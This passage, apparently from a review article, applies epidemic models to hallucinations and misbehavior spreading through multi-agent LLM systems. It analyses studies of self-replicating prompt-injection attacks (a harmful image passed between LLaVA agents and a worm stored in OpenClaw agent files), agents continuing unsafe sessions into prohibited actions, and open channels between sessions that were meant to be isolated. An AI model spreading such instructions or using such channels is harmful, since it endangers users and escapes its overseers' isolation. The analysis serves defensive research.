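At every step, a two-state model records only that the agent has adopted the error, even though the error gets harder to catch as agents rewrite it. Anyone with the planner's documents can compare 40,000 with 4,000. To catch the error in the figure of 200 sorters, a checker also needs to know how many parcels one sorter handles. The sentence about labor costs contains no number to check, and the recommendation may even be right if the sorting line would pay for itself at 4,000 parcels a day.

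Corrections can be partial too. If someone corrects the plan after the staffing worker has finished, the request for 200 sorters remains. A cautious reviewer might replace the parcel count with "high volume", which is vaguer but still false, or delete it and leave the proposal without one. An epidemic model has to count each of these as either a recovery or no change.

### Four states and three checks

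Singh and Pawar (2026) use four states instead of two in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. In their model, a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement produced by a language model) starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally an approved conclusion, a state they call "invisible".

In one example, a researcher agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. An analyst calculates an 8.3 percent rise over the previous year, a writer blames supply-chain disruptions, and a reviewer without source documents approves the text. The increase that the writer explains never happened. A rise of 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion implies about $65.7 billion the year before, so costs had fallen by 4 percent.

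Singh and Pawar ran a line of four such agents on 140 questions about company filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher agent's output, most of them dollar amounts changed by 15 to 40 percent. Each later agent saw only its predecessor's text. At each of the three handoffs, a simple program compared the numbers with reference values and passed on a correction when it found a mismatch.

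The program caught 75.4 percent of the planted errors at the first handoff, 51.7 percent at the second and 10.7 percent at the third. The escape probabilities are therefore 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent. Singh and Pawar multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

By this calculation, about 85 of the 346 errors would get past the first check, 41 past the second and 37 past the third. The final reports contained 56, or 16.2 percent. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers that the program failed to match after an agent reformatted or rounded them.

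### Errors with a history

The model is a first-order Markov chain, so the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. Every error that reaches the writer therefore has the same chance of escaping the next check, whatever happened to it earlier.

Multiplying along the chain also requires each probability to apply only to the errors that escaped the previous checks. The paper's totals rule this out. If the second check had caught 51.7 percent of the errors that escaped the first, the two together would have caught 88 percent, but all three together caught only 76.9 percent. The three rates must therefore be shares of all the planted errors, and the checks mostly caught the same ones.

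Of the 85 errors that escaped the first check, the other two caught only 5. An error that escaped the first check therefore had a 94 percent chance of escaping the others, compared with 43 percent when the probabilities are multiplied. By the corrected calculation, 80 errors escaped every check, but the final reports contained only 56, so agents must have dropped or changed at least 24.

A separate experiment without corrections shows the same dependence on history. GPT-4o, working without source documents, and a program with reference values each checked all four agents' outputs for the planted errors. In 263 cases, at least one of them detected the error in the writer's text. In 250 of these, they had also detected it in the analyst's text, and they missed it in the reviewer's text in 2. In the other 13, they had missed it in the analyst's text, and they missed it again in the reviewer's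 text in 11. The second group is small, but the two rates of missed errors should be equal in a first-order chain of detected and missed errors.

This is probably because some errors are harder to catch than others at every stage. When Singh and Pawar tested four other models on the researcher's output, the models detected 71 to 98 percent of the false percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the false dollar amounts. The errors that escape one check are mostly the hard ones, and a single escape probability per handoff doesn't account for this.

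The four states are also less informative than their names suggest. Singh and Pawar assign an error's state by its position in the pipeline, without classifying what the error has become. In their Boeing example, the writer's sentence still contains the raw figure of $71.2 billion. In the supposedly invisible state, at least one of the two methods still detected 76.3 percent of the errors.

### Hidden or gone

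GPT-4o detected 72.0 percent of the planted errors in the researcher's output and 50.9 percent in the reviewer's. The program's detection rate fell from 91.9 to 67.1 percent. Singh and Pawar conclude that rewriting hides errors. But these are percentages of all 346 errors, including any that were no longer in the text. In a similar pipeline that ran on another model and had no checks, only 60.7 percent of the wrong numbers were still in the final report. The 23.7 percent of errors that neither method detected at the end may include some that were gone, so that figure is an upper limit on the share that were well hidden.

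The 60.7 percent figure has the opposite weakness. It probably understates adoption, because it evidently counts only numbers that match the planted ones. If an agent drops the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3 percent rise, the error counts as gone.

Singh and Pawar also claim that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Checks at every handoff reduced error survival from 60.7 to 16.2 percent, while survival was 58.4 percent when the same check came after the reviewer. However, the final check could only detect errors, not correct them, so it could not lower survival and the 2.3-point difference must be chance. The experiment therefore compares correcting errors with not correcting them. Early correction still has an obvious advantage, since no agent has yet calculated from the wrong number.

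Even early correction often left the report incomplete. In 87 of the 266 cases where the checks caught an error, the program suppressed the wrong value but the next agent did not insert the right one, so the report contained neither.

### A chain that lowers the error score

Other chains appear to remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B answer questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

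The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1. The score combines a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment. A higher score means more hallucination. In chains of three agents, the average fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains and from 0.795 to 0.790 in the shorter ones. A single agent that retrieved documents before answering scored 0.352 for hallucination and 0.815 for accuracy. The chain of three therefore had the best hallucination score but not the most accurate answers.

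Jamshidi and colleagues explain this by following individual claims from one agent to the next. The right-hand column compares their categories with the SIS epidemic model.

| What happened to the claim | Share of cases, percent | Equivalent in SIS |
|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 35.2 | Recovery |
| False claim kept | 21.3 | Still infected |
| False claim weakened | 19.4 | None |
| Claim deleted | 11.4 | None |
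| False claim amplified | 7.3 | None |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8 | None |
| Claim changed into another | 1.6 | None |

The SIS model has an equivalent for little more than half of these cases. Deleting claims can make an answer more accurate but less complete. Suppose an answer contains eight true claims and four false ones, and the next agent deletes all four false claims and two of the true ones. The share of false claims drops from a third to zero, but the reader learns six facts instead of eight.

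### Position or model

The decline in scores along the chain is hard to interpret because each model always held the same position. Llama's average score in the main experiment equals the third agent's to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's equals the first agent's, so GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek second and Llama third. If Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than the other models, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another.

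The researchers also tried all six orders, which partly separates the two effects. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, 0.286 or 0.304 with DeepSeek last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last, so the choice of last model matters. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so reading two other answers apparently lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09. This drop is smaller than the 0.15 in the main experiment, but the choice of last model can't explain it.

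Jamshidi and colleagues also propose an equation for the score h of agent i:

h_i = αh_{i−1} + b + noise,

where α is the share of the previous agent's score that carries over and b is what the question itself contributes. If α is below one, the score settles at b/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, it settles at 0.2 however bad the first answer was. Unlike a classical cascade model, this one allows new errors to arise at every step. But it is first-order, like Singh and Pawar's chain, although in this experiment each agent reads all the earlier answers and not just the last. The researchers leave the estimation of such coefficients for future work, so nobody has tested the equation's predictions.

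### When agents can correct what they receive

The two studies are compatible because their agents had different information. In the financial pipeline, a reviewer has no filing to check a plausible wrong figure against. In the question-answering chain, every agent sees the original question and several answers, and the models probably learned about photosynthesis and DNA in training. Scores were in fact lowest on those two topics, at about 0.27, and highest on black holes, at 0.49.

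The studies also measure different things. One measures whether a particular planted number survives, while the other averages over all the claims in an answer. A chain can improve the average and still carry one serious error to the end. As in the financial pipeline, a score may also be lower partly because errors have become harder to detect.

In *MemDoctor* (2026), a distorted value in an agent's long-term memory raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. A transmission probability measured without the source documents will therefore be much too high for a team that has them.

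*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that errors persisted in single handoffs even when the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct them. The receivers' answers shifted toward the specific wrong answer in the message, so the message did more than distract them.

The message's format may also matter. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that earlier studies of such relays kept the format fixed. Singh and Pawar likewise passed on only free text. If the planner had sent the parcel count in a labeled field with a page reference, both workers could have looked it up, but neither chain experiment tested this.

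### Thirty rewrites

In an older simulation, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, 2025) had copies of GPT-4o rewrite ten short news articles 30 times in a row. Each copy played one of 21 characters, such as a medical expert, a young parent or a religious leader, and saw only the previous version, with no way to return to the original. After every rewrite, a language model checked how many of ten factual questions the text still answered correctly.

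The study labels a chain "propaganda" if it loses more than three answers on average. That name is misleading, because the study measures lost information and counts a fact cut for brevity the same as a falsified one.

When the same character did all 30 rewrites, 66 of 210 chains reached this worst category. When the characters were mixed at random, 179 did, or 85 percent. Neutral news agencies and experts lost few facts on their own, but in a mixed chain they received texts that had already lost many. If lost facts can't return, a chain keeps only the facts that every member keeps. Even if each rewrite keeps a fact with probability 0.95, the fact survives 30 rewrites only about 21 percent of the time.

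Mixing models therefore made results worse here, whereas using different models in sequence improved the score in the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues. This difference is again consistent with what each agent could see. The average loss in mixed chains also varied with the story's content, from 1.2 facts for one education story to 8.1 for a technology story.

In some mixed chains, the number of lost facts rose to five and then fell back to one or zero. A rewriter can't recover a fact from a text that no longer contains it, so these reversals probably come from inconsistent marking or correct guesses by the model.

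### Measuring each agent's response

A more general approach is to measure how each agent transforms an error and then combine the measurements. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REPA. It runs a team of agents twice on the same question with the same settings, once with clean input and once with a planted error. A language model then compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input changed and how much its output changed.

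It gives four scores, one each for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source, and irrelevant content. The paper calls these channels. REPA then fits two maps for each agent:

change in input = A × (changes in everything the agent receives),

change in output = M × (change in input).

The assembly map A describes how the original error and other agents' messages combine in the input an agent reads. The response map M describes what the agent does with that input. Both are matrices without negative entries. An entry in M can turn a factual error in the input into a departure from the source in the output. A model with one state per agent can't represent this change.

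In the warehouse team with a single channel, suppose the error changes the planner's output by 0.6 and each worker passes on half of that, or 0.3. The reviewer gives each of the two drafts a weight of 0.5, so its input changes by 0.3. If it passes on 40 percent of that change, the final report changes by 0.12. Adding the routes through the two workers gives the same total, since each contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

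REPA does the same for larger teams by multiplying the maps along each route and adding up the routes. If work returns to an agent for another round, REPA treats that round as a new agent, so the sum has a finite number of terms. The method also works for the one-way chain, where the spectral radius was zero and the growth condition failed.

The method makes its own restrictive assumption that doubling the change in an agent's input doubles the change in its output. An agent that accepts a figure of 40,000 parcels but rejects 40 million as absurd violates this assumption. A change from the clean run also isn't always an error, because the clean run may have been wrong.

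### Good rankings, rough sizes

Yu and colleagues fitted the maps on one set of questions and used them to predict the final output on others. They tested six team structures, including a line, a debate and a mesh, with three Qwen models from Alibaba. For comparison, they tried three simpler rules that predict the final output directly from the original error. The scalar rule multiplies the error by a single number, the diagonal rule uses one number per channel, and the direct matrix also lets channels affect each other.

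The rank correlation in the table is 1 if a method correctly orders all the experimental conditions by how strongly the output responds. The absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and measured changes.

| Measure | Model | Scalar | Diagonal | Direct matrix | REPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
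| Rank correlation | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Mean absolute error | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mean absolute error | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Mean absolute error | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

REPA ranks conditions far better than the scalar rule does, but its absolute error is only 0.04 to 0.05 lower. An engineer could use it to decide which of two conditions is more dangerous, but not to estimate the size of the damage. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the absolute error from 0.02 to 0.49. On photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its predictions of the size of the change were off by 0.39 on average.

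The scalar rule does not account for which agents read which, and it uses the same number wherever in the team the error starts. An independent cascade with a single transmission probability p accounts for these links, so it can predict different outcomes for different starting points. Yu and colleagues did not test such a cascade, so the scalar rule's failure does not show that the independent cascade model fails too. Their results are only indirect evidence that a single transmission probability is too simple.

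Unlike the earlier curve fits, the predictions cover new questions, but only for the same teams and models used in the fitting. The scoring was also flawed because the language model that compared the runs was given information about the planted error, though it was told not to treat this as evidence. Yu and colleagues checked a different scoring procedure against other models, and acknowledge that this check doesn't validate the scores behind the predictions.

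A simpler version of REPA can also be used to find a faulty agent. It subtracts the part of each agent's decline that its upstream contacts explain, then picks the agent with the largest remaining decline. It found the faulty agent in 77 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a method that uses only each agent's own change. But the faulty agent in this test always produced the first draft, so the test favored any method that tends to pick upstream agents. In a repair test with faults in different places, restoring the one agent that REPA picked raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the 0.32 of an intact team.

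### One agent misled, or all of them

Yu and colleagues also varied how many agents received the planted error directly. Under localized exposure, only one agent received it directly. Under common exposure, the error was in the task description, so every agent that read the description received it. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles.

Averaged over the six kinds of team, common exposure lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while localized exposure lowered it by only about 2 to 4. In the mesh of Qwen2.5-14B agents, common exposure cut accuracy from 38 to 8 percent. Common exposure leaves no agent with a clean version of the task, so agents can fail together without errors spreading between them.

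The small loss under localized exposure shows that an error can spread only weakly when other agents still have the correct information. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, no later agent had the correct information, and most of the wrong numbers reached the final report.

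## Recovery, relapse and epidemic models

Agents that have adopted an error sometimes give it up again. Epidemic models describe this with a constant recovery rate, δ, which is a fair simplification for a disease that most people clear in about a week. A language-model agent has no equivalent of an immune system, and it usually drops an error because the text in its context has changed. Its recovery therefore depends on who changes that text, when they change it, and which copies they miss.

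### Four kinds of recovery

Suppose an engineer discovers that the staffing worker in the warehouse team has adopted the figure of 40,000 parcels. The engineer has four options.

| What the engineer does | What can bring the error back | Closest epidemic state |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the figure in the worker's context | The planner repeats 40,000, or the worker rereads the old plan | Recovered if the worker now rejects the figure, otherwise susceptible |
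| Resets the worker's context | The worker receives the same plan again | Susceptible |
| Quarantines the worker, so that no other agent reads its messages | The engineer reconnects it | Recovered, as far as the other agents are concerned |
| Deletes the figure from the worker's long-term memory | Copies remain in drafts or shared files | Susceptible |

In SIR, recovery ends both the spreading and the risk of reinfection, but for agents one often ends without the other. A quarantined worker infects nobody, but it still holds the false figure and will use it as soon as the engineer reconnects it. A corrected worker may reject 40,000 for as long as the correction stays in its context. If the software later resets that context, the worker loses the correction and becomes susceptible again.

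SIS and SIR both assume that members catch the infection only from others who are infected at the time, so in either model an outbreak is over once no member is infected. Stored text violates this assumption. If the staffing worker saved its request for 200 sorters in a shared folder, another agent can pick up the error next week, when no agent in the team still holds it. SIS looks like the safer default because it does not assume immunity, but it does not account for this route of infection either.

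### Instructions that copy themselves

Epidemic models suit language-model agents best when a message causes its own retransmission. An agent that follows a self-copying instruction sends it on regardless of the task, and so becomes a new source almost automatically. An ordinary error, such as a wrong parcel count, reaches the next agent only if it happens to be useful for the next draft.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote population equations for an early case of this kind in *Agent Smith*. They simulated up to a million copies of LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both images and text. In conversation, the agents passed each other an image that made them behave harmfully.

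In each round, the agents form random pairs, in which one agent asks a question and the other answers. Only the asker can infect its partner. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects a partner that doesn't have it, and δ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. In a random pair, the asker is a carrier and the answerer is not with probability c(1 − c). There are half as many pairs as agents, so the share of carriers changes according to

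c(t+1) = (1 − δ)c(t) + ½βc(t)[1 − c(t)].

In continuous time this becomes

dc/dt = ½βc(1 − c) − δc,

which is the SIS equation with β/2 in place of β. The image spreads if β is greater than 2δ, and the share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2δ/β. Otherwise the image dies out, however many carriers there were at the start. Carriers don't always behave harmfully. If they do so with probability α in a given round, the share of agents behaving harmfully is αc.

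For example, with 1,000 agents, 10 of them carriers, and with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the number of carriers at first grows by a factor of 1 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.3 per round. The first equation gives 12 percent carriers after 10 rounds, 59 percent after 20 and 74 percent after 30, before levelling off at 75 percent. If δ rises to 0.5, the factor drops to 0.9, and only three or four carriers remain after 10 rounds.

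Larger populations offer little protection, because the time the image takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of population size. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with β = 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

They also report that the theory fits their simulations, and that one carrier among a million agents led to nearly complete infection within 27 to 31 rounds. That speed is hard to reconcile with the equations. Only about half of the carriers ask a question in any round, so the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average, even if every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers. Starting from one carrier, this gives about 290,000 after 31 rounds. The run presumably differed from the description, perhaps by starting with more carriers.

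The constant recovery rate is also questionable. Each agent in this simulation stores a fixed number of recent images and drops the oldest when a new one arrives, so it recovers when it drops the harmful image. An agent with room for 10 images keeps the harmful one until 10 others have arrived. It receives an image only when it answers, so this takes about 20 rounds. If it receives another copy before then, the count starts again. Once most agents are carriers, nearly every agent receives a new copy before dropping the old one, and in practice never recovers. The effective δ therefore falls as the infection spreads, and an equation with a fixed δ will tend to underestimate the final level of infection. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that both rates may vary between rounds and treat them as averages.

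### Measured transmission and projected epidemics

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying instruction on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal-agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. The tests used five language models and ran in isolated networks. The instruction is stored in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. A restart would clear an ordinary error from the context, but it doesn't count as recovery in this case because the agent reads the instruction again when the next session starts.

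The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. This rate resembles the transmission probability p of an independent cascade, but differs from it because an infected agent can approach the same target several times. It is also an average over models and routes that differ considerably; by one of the three routes, the attack succeeded in 82 percent of trials.

Zhang and colleagues also observed chains of up to five transmissions without further help from the attacker. If each transmission succeeded with a constant probability of 0.63, about 10 percent of chains would reach five. Chains weakened mainly because language models garbled the instruction when they passed it on as text, so later copies may be less infectious than earlier ones.

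These trials measured a success rate of 63 percent, which is not enough to predict how far the attack would spread. The reproduction number is the success rate multiplied by the number of new agents that an infected agent contacts before someone cleans it. If it contacts one, the reproduction number is 0.63 and the outbreak dies out. If it contacts five, the number is 3.15, and an SIS model projects that 68 percent of agents will be infected in the long run. Any reproduction number or long-run infection level for this attack is therefore a projection that depends on assumed rates of contact and cleaning.

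The cleaning and contact rates also depend on how owners configure their agents. An isolation setting that OpenClaw already offers stopped the attack completely, but hardly any of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined used the controls that would break the cycle.

### Misbehavior passed between sessions

Self-copying instructions need an attacker, but Wu, Ying and colleagues propose in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (September 2026) that misbehavior can also spread among agents without one. They wrote the paper in response to reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorized message boards.

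In their account, infection applies to sessions, meaning single runs of an agent with their own context, so two sessions of the same base model can be in different states. A session is susceptible while its context is clean, exposed once it has received an unsafe plan, and infected once it acts on the plan or produces more of it. It counts as recovered if it corrects itself or somebody isolates or resets it. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, and a reset session becomes susceptible again.

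Unlike the classical models, this one lets a session become infected without any contact. If a session goes wrong on its own with probability p at each decision, and M decisions are independent, the chance of at least one seed is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

With p = 0.0001 and 20,000 independent decisions, the probability of at least one failure is about 86 percent. A failure that is very rare in a single session can therefore be likely to occur somewhere in a large population. How far it then spreads depends on transmission between agents.

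Sessions may run on different models, which differ in how readily they adopt a plan and how long they stay infected. Wu and colleagues handle this with a matrix K. Its entry for infections that pass from type a to type b is

K(a→b) = [λ(a→b)/δ(a)] × q(a→b),

where λ is the rate at which an infected session of type a hands material to sessions of type b, δ(a) is its recovery rate, and q is the average chance that the receiver adopts the plan. The fraction λ/δ is the expected number of handovers before the session recovers. The reproduction number is the spectral radius of K, found in the same way as the spectral radius of a network. If all sessions are alike, it is just the number of handovers multiplied by q.

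Suppose every infected session hands its work to one type A session and one type B session every three hours. Type A sessions stay infected for three hours on average, and type B sessions for two. A type A session that receives the work adopts the plan with probability 0.6, and a type B session does so with probability 0.3. These values give the following matrix:

| | New infections of type A | New infections of type B |
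|---|---|---|
| From one infected session of type A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| From one infected session of type B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Two infected sessions of type A and one of type B produce, on average, 2 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6 of type A and 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 of type B. Both numbers are 0.8 times what they were, so the reproduction number is 0.8 and outbreaks die out. Over all generations, a seed of type A leads to 5.5 infected sessions on average, including itself, and a seed of type B leads to 4. If operators take twice as long to contain both types, every entry doubles, the reproduction number becomes 1.6, and a large outbreak is possible.

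Wu and colleagues measured only some of the quantities in this formula. They built 20 test scenarios in which an agent could carry out a prohibited action. Each agent received a normal task, a direct request for the prohibited action, or the record of an unfinished session in which that action was the next step, with an instruction to continue. Across four model setups, agents carried out the action in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks and 40 to 95 percent of unfinished sessions. The rate of harm was 5 to 45 percentage points higher for unfinished sessions than for direct requests.

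If all sessions are identical and q is between 0.40 and 0.95, the reproduction number would exceed one if an infected session made more than 2.5 handovers at the lowest q, or more than about 1.05 at the highest. However, a modified model with weakened safeguards wrote the experiment's unsafe records. Messages that ordinary agents write after going wrong on their own may be more or less persuasive than those records.

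The low rate for normal tasks also doesn't show that spontaneous failures are rare. Each setup ran each scenario once, so 5 percent is one case out of 20, and even zero cases would be compatible with a true rate of more than 10 percent. The share of agents that didn't carry out the action includes timeouts and failed attempts as well as refusals, so it can't be used as the recovery rate.

In a separate audit of 14 public test setups, Wu and colleagues looked for ways that sessions meant to be isolated could exchange information. In one setup, they sent data from one session's environment to another's over a network that the default settings had left open. No language model took part, so the test shows that a path existed but not that agents would find it. The rates of contact and recovery, and therefore K and the reproduction number, remain unmeasured. The researchers list measuring them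 as future work and don't claim to have observed an outbreak.

### Alarm among simulated evacuees

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, compared epidemic models with a curve of agents that did recover. In her simulation, 24 agents leave a building with several rooms and gather in a safe area outside. One agent starts in a panic. Every few seconds, Google's language model gemini-3.1-flash-lite determines how each agent feels and behaves, based on the agent's personality, recent memories, surroundings and what it sees and hears of other agents. No rule transfers emotions directly from one agent to another.

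An agent's feelings have two coordinates, pleasantness and arousal, each between −1 and 1. Durupinar counted an agent as alarmed if its pleasantness was below 0 and its arousal was above 0.35. Averaged over 20 runs of 180 seconds, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5 percent to a peak of 47 percent within 20 seconds, fell as the agents reached safety, and settled at about 22 percent.

She fitted three models to this curve. Besides SIR and SIS, she tried a version of SIS with a threshold-like response,

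dI/dt = βI^h(1 − I) − δI,

where h = 1 gives the ordinary SIS model. With h above 1, a small alarmed group has less than its proportional effect, so the alarm may need a critical mass to spread.

| Model | Typical error, percentage points | Behavior after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| SIR | 12.8 | Must eventually fall to zero |
| SIS | 7.6 | Has no peak, and levels off |
| SIS with threshold-like response | 7.6 | Has no peak, and levels off |

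Neither SIR nor SIS could match both phases with one pair of parameters. SIR has no lasting plateau, so it could only approximate the observed one with a recovery rate near zero. This raised the reproduction number to 5.0, which Durupinar considers uninterpretable.

SIS has the opposite problem, in that it cannot reproduce a rise followed by a fall. Its rate of change depends only on the current share I, so the equation gives only one rate for I = 0.3, but the observed curve passes through 30 percent twice, once going up and once coming down. An SIS curve that starts below its final level rises towards it and never overshoots.

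The threshold variant has the same limitation for every value of h. The fitted h was close to one and did not reduce the error, and Durupinar concludes that the data give no evidence of a critical mass. That is correct, but the data also give little evidence against one, because the largest misfit comes from a feature of the curve that no value of h can reproduce.

A modeler could use one pair of parameters inside the building and another in the safe area. To produce a plateau of 22 percent, the second pair would need a β about 1.3 times as large as δ. But the fall in alarm would then come from the move to the safe area, which every agent could perceive for itself, and the modeler would have to specify when that move happened.

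The scene itself may also have contributed to the rise. In a shorter version of the evacuation, agents with alarmed neighbors tended to become slightly more distressed at the next step. This association disappeared once Durupinar compared only moments within the same run and controlled for a general trend over time. The agents may have caught alarm from each other, reacted separately to the evacuation, or both, and a fitted β would combine the two effects.

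The late alarmed share ranged from zero in some runs to 76 percent in others, so the 22 percent average doesn't describe a typical evacuation. When she fitted SIS to each run separately, the ratio β/δ was above one in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 1.4, but the data were insufficient to determine β and δ individually.

Both epidemic models also assume that everyone can meet everyone. In another of her scenarios, 26 agents stood in a long, narrow lane with four panicked agents at one end. The alarm moved down the lane at roughly one meter per second but often stopped before reaching the other end. At some point, 97 percent of the other agents within 12 meters of the panicked four became alarmed, compared with 15 percent of the farthest group. A single equation for the whole crowd cannot represent this difference.

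### False beliefs that outlive their source

The evacuees calmed down partly because their surroundings changed. An agent that keeps receiving the same false claim from its surroundings may never recover. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, using an analogy with the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

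Each of their groups has five honest agents and one fabricator, an agent instructed to promote a false claim. In each round, every agent reads its contacts' messages, searches a small simulated web, consults its private memory and then accepts the claim, rejects it or remains uncertain. It also rewrites its memory for the next round. The fabricator and any honest agents that accept the claim publish articles supporting it, so an agent searching for evidence can find an article by an honest agent that accepted the claim one round earlier.

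The researchers wrote 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a seventh member of a pop group. When asked directly, the ten models tested accepted at most 9 percent of the claims. After ten rounds in a group, the models accepted between 34 and 96 percent, depending on the model and the network.

To test persistence in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, researchers removed the fabricator at round 5 but left all articles and memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of claims had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at every level of plausibility. For impossible claims, such as ones that contradict a mathematical definition, acceptance went from 71.4 to 71.1 percent with Qwen and stayed at 56.9 percent with Llama. Acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher in groups where the fabricator remained active.

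A flat curve like this doesn't reveal the recovery rate. The curve could be flat because no agent gave up the claim, so that δ is close to zero, or because about as many agents adopted the claim in each round as gave it up, as in an SIS model that has reached its final level. Distinguishing these would require following individual agents from round to round.

The shared web adds a third possibility, which neither model includes. Suppose that in each round an agent that doubts the claim finds a false article and adopts the claim with probability 0.5, and an agent that believes it gives it up with probability 0.1. The share of believers settles where the two flows are equal, at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. Agents get the claim from the articles rather than from each other, so removing every believer would reduce their number for only a few rounds, and the belief would persist as long as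 the articles stayed online.

The persistence test doesn't show whether the articles or the memories sustained belief in the claim, because both stayed in place. Other tests with Qwen3-8B help explain how agents came to accept claims. Acceptance was 85 percent when agents had only the web, 28 percent when they had only conversation and 7 percent when they had only their own memories. It was still 83 percent when honest agents never published, though the fabricator kept publishing in that test. These results suggest that web articles matter most for adoption. They don't show what sustains a belief afterwards, because neither comparison removed the fabricator partway through. A direct test would remove the fabricator and then delete the articles in some groups and the memories in others.

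Yu, Wang and colleagues found that corrections reduced acceptance of the false claim. They introduced the corrections after round 5, once the fabricator had gone. Final acceptance was 84.4 percent without a correction, 57.1 percent when they added one article refuting the claim, and 27.8 percent when they sent every agent a notice that the claim was false. The same agents thus had almost no net recovery without a correction and a great deal with one, so the recovery rate δ depends on what people do about an error at least as much as on the agents.

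Some beliefs survived even a direct notice, which is consistent with the hysteresis that Banerjee and Moghaddas measured, but this experiment can't show whether older beliefs are harder to correct, because all corrections came at the same time. Xie and colleagues studied late correction, but their measure counts the error accumulated before the correction, which grows with delay even if reversal is just as easy. Suppose one more agent adopts an error in each round, and a correction always works at once. Correcting the team after round 2 leaves 1 + 2 = 3 rounds of work by misled agents, while correcting it after round 5 leaves 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, five times as many, although the correction works equally well in both cases. This is a good reason to correct early, but showing that errors become entrenched would require giving the same correction at different times and comparing how many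 agents accept it.

### SIR as part of the simulation

In some simulations, agents recover because the researchers wrote recovery into the rules. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed a few agents with fixed extreme views among 104 agents with about six contacts each. A conventional epidemic model determined which agents the extreme message reached and how strongly. The language model then received the resulting text and rated from 1 to 7 how much it agreed with various positions.

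By default the researchers used SI, which is SIR without recovery. In their SIR version, an infected agent infects each susceptible contact with probability 0.45 per step and recovers with probability 0.1. Because these probabilities are settings, the curve of infected agents over time would follow SIR closely whichever language model the agents used, and even if they used none. The curve therefore can't be evidence that SIR describes how language-model agents influence each other.

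The same caution applies to results that depend on the imposed rule. In a scenario about a financial crisis, the ratings of ordinary agents moved by about 2.8 points with either one extremist or ten. Under SI, a message from a single seed eventually reaches everyone in a connected network, and the number of seeds mainly affects the speed, so the similarity may be due to the rule rather than to how impressionable the model is.

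The rule did not fix the agents' ratings, so these still provide evidence of how the language models responded to the message. In an election scenario under the default SI rule, ordinary agents running on three of the four models moved about 2.8 points towards the extremists in the first round and stayed there. Those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.5 points in the first round, but only 1.0 point remained after the second and 0.7 after the fifth. Under the rule, every agent that the message had reached was still infected.

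The experiment can't quite establish that Claude recovers and the other models don't. All four models started from the same set of ratings, and Chen and colleagues did not repeatedly survey each model without extremists, so part of the first-round jump may be the difference between those starting ratings and the ratings the model would have given on its own. The later fall is harder to explain this way, because it is measured against Claude's own earlier ratings. If the fall is a recovery, its speed depends on the base model, and most of it happened in a single round, whereas a constant δ would have spread it over several.

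## Shared base models and failures that only look like spreading

A shared base model has two effects that are easy to confuse. It can cause common-cause failure, where agents make the same mistake without exchanging a message, so there is no cascade. It can also make real cascades larger by making all the agents susceptible to the same message, since a wording that convinces one copy will probably convince the others.

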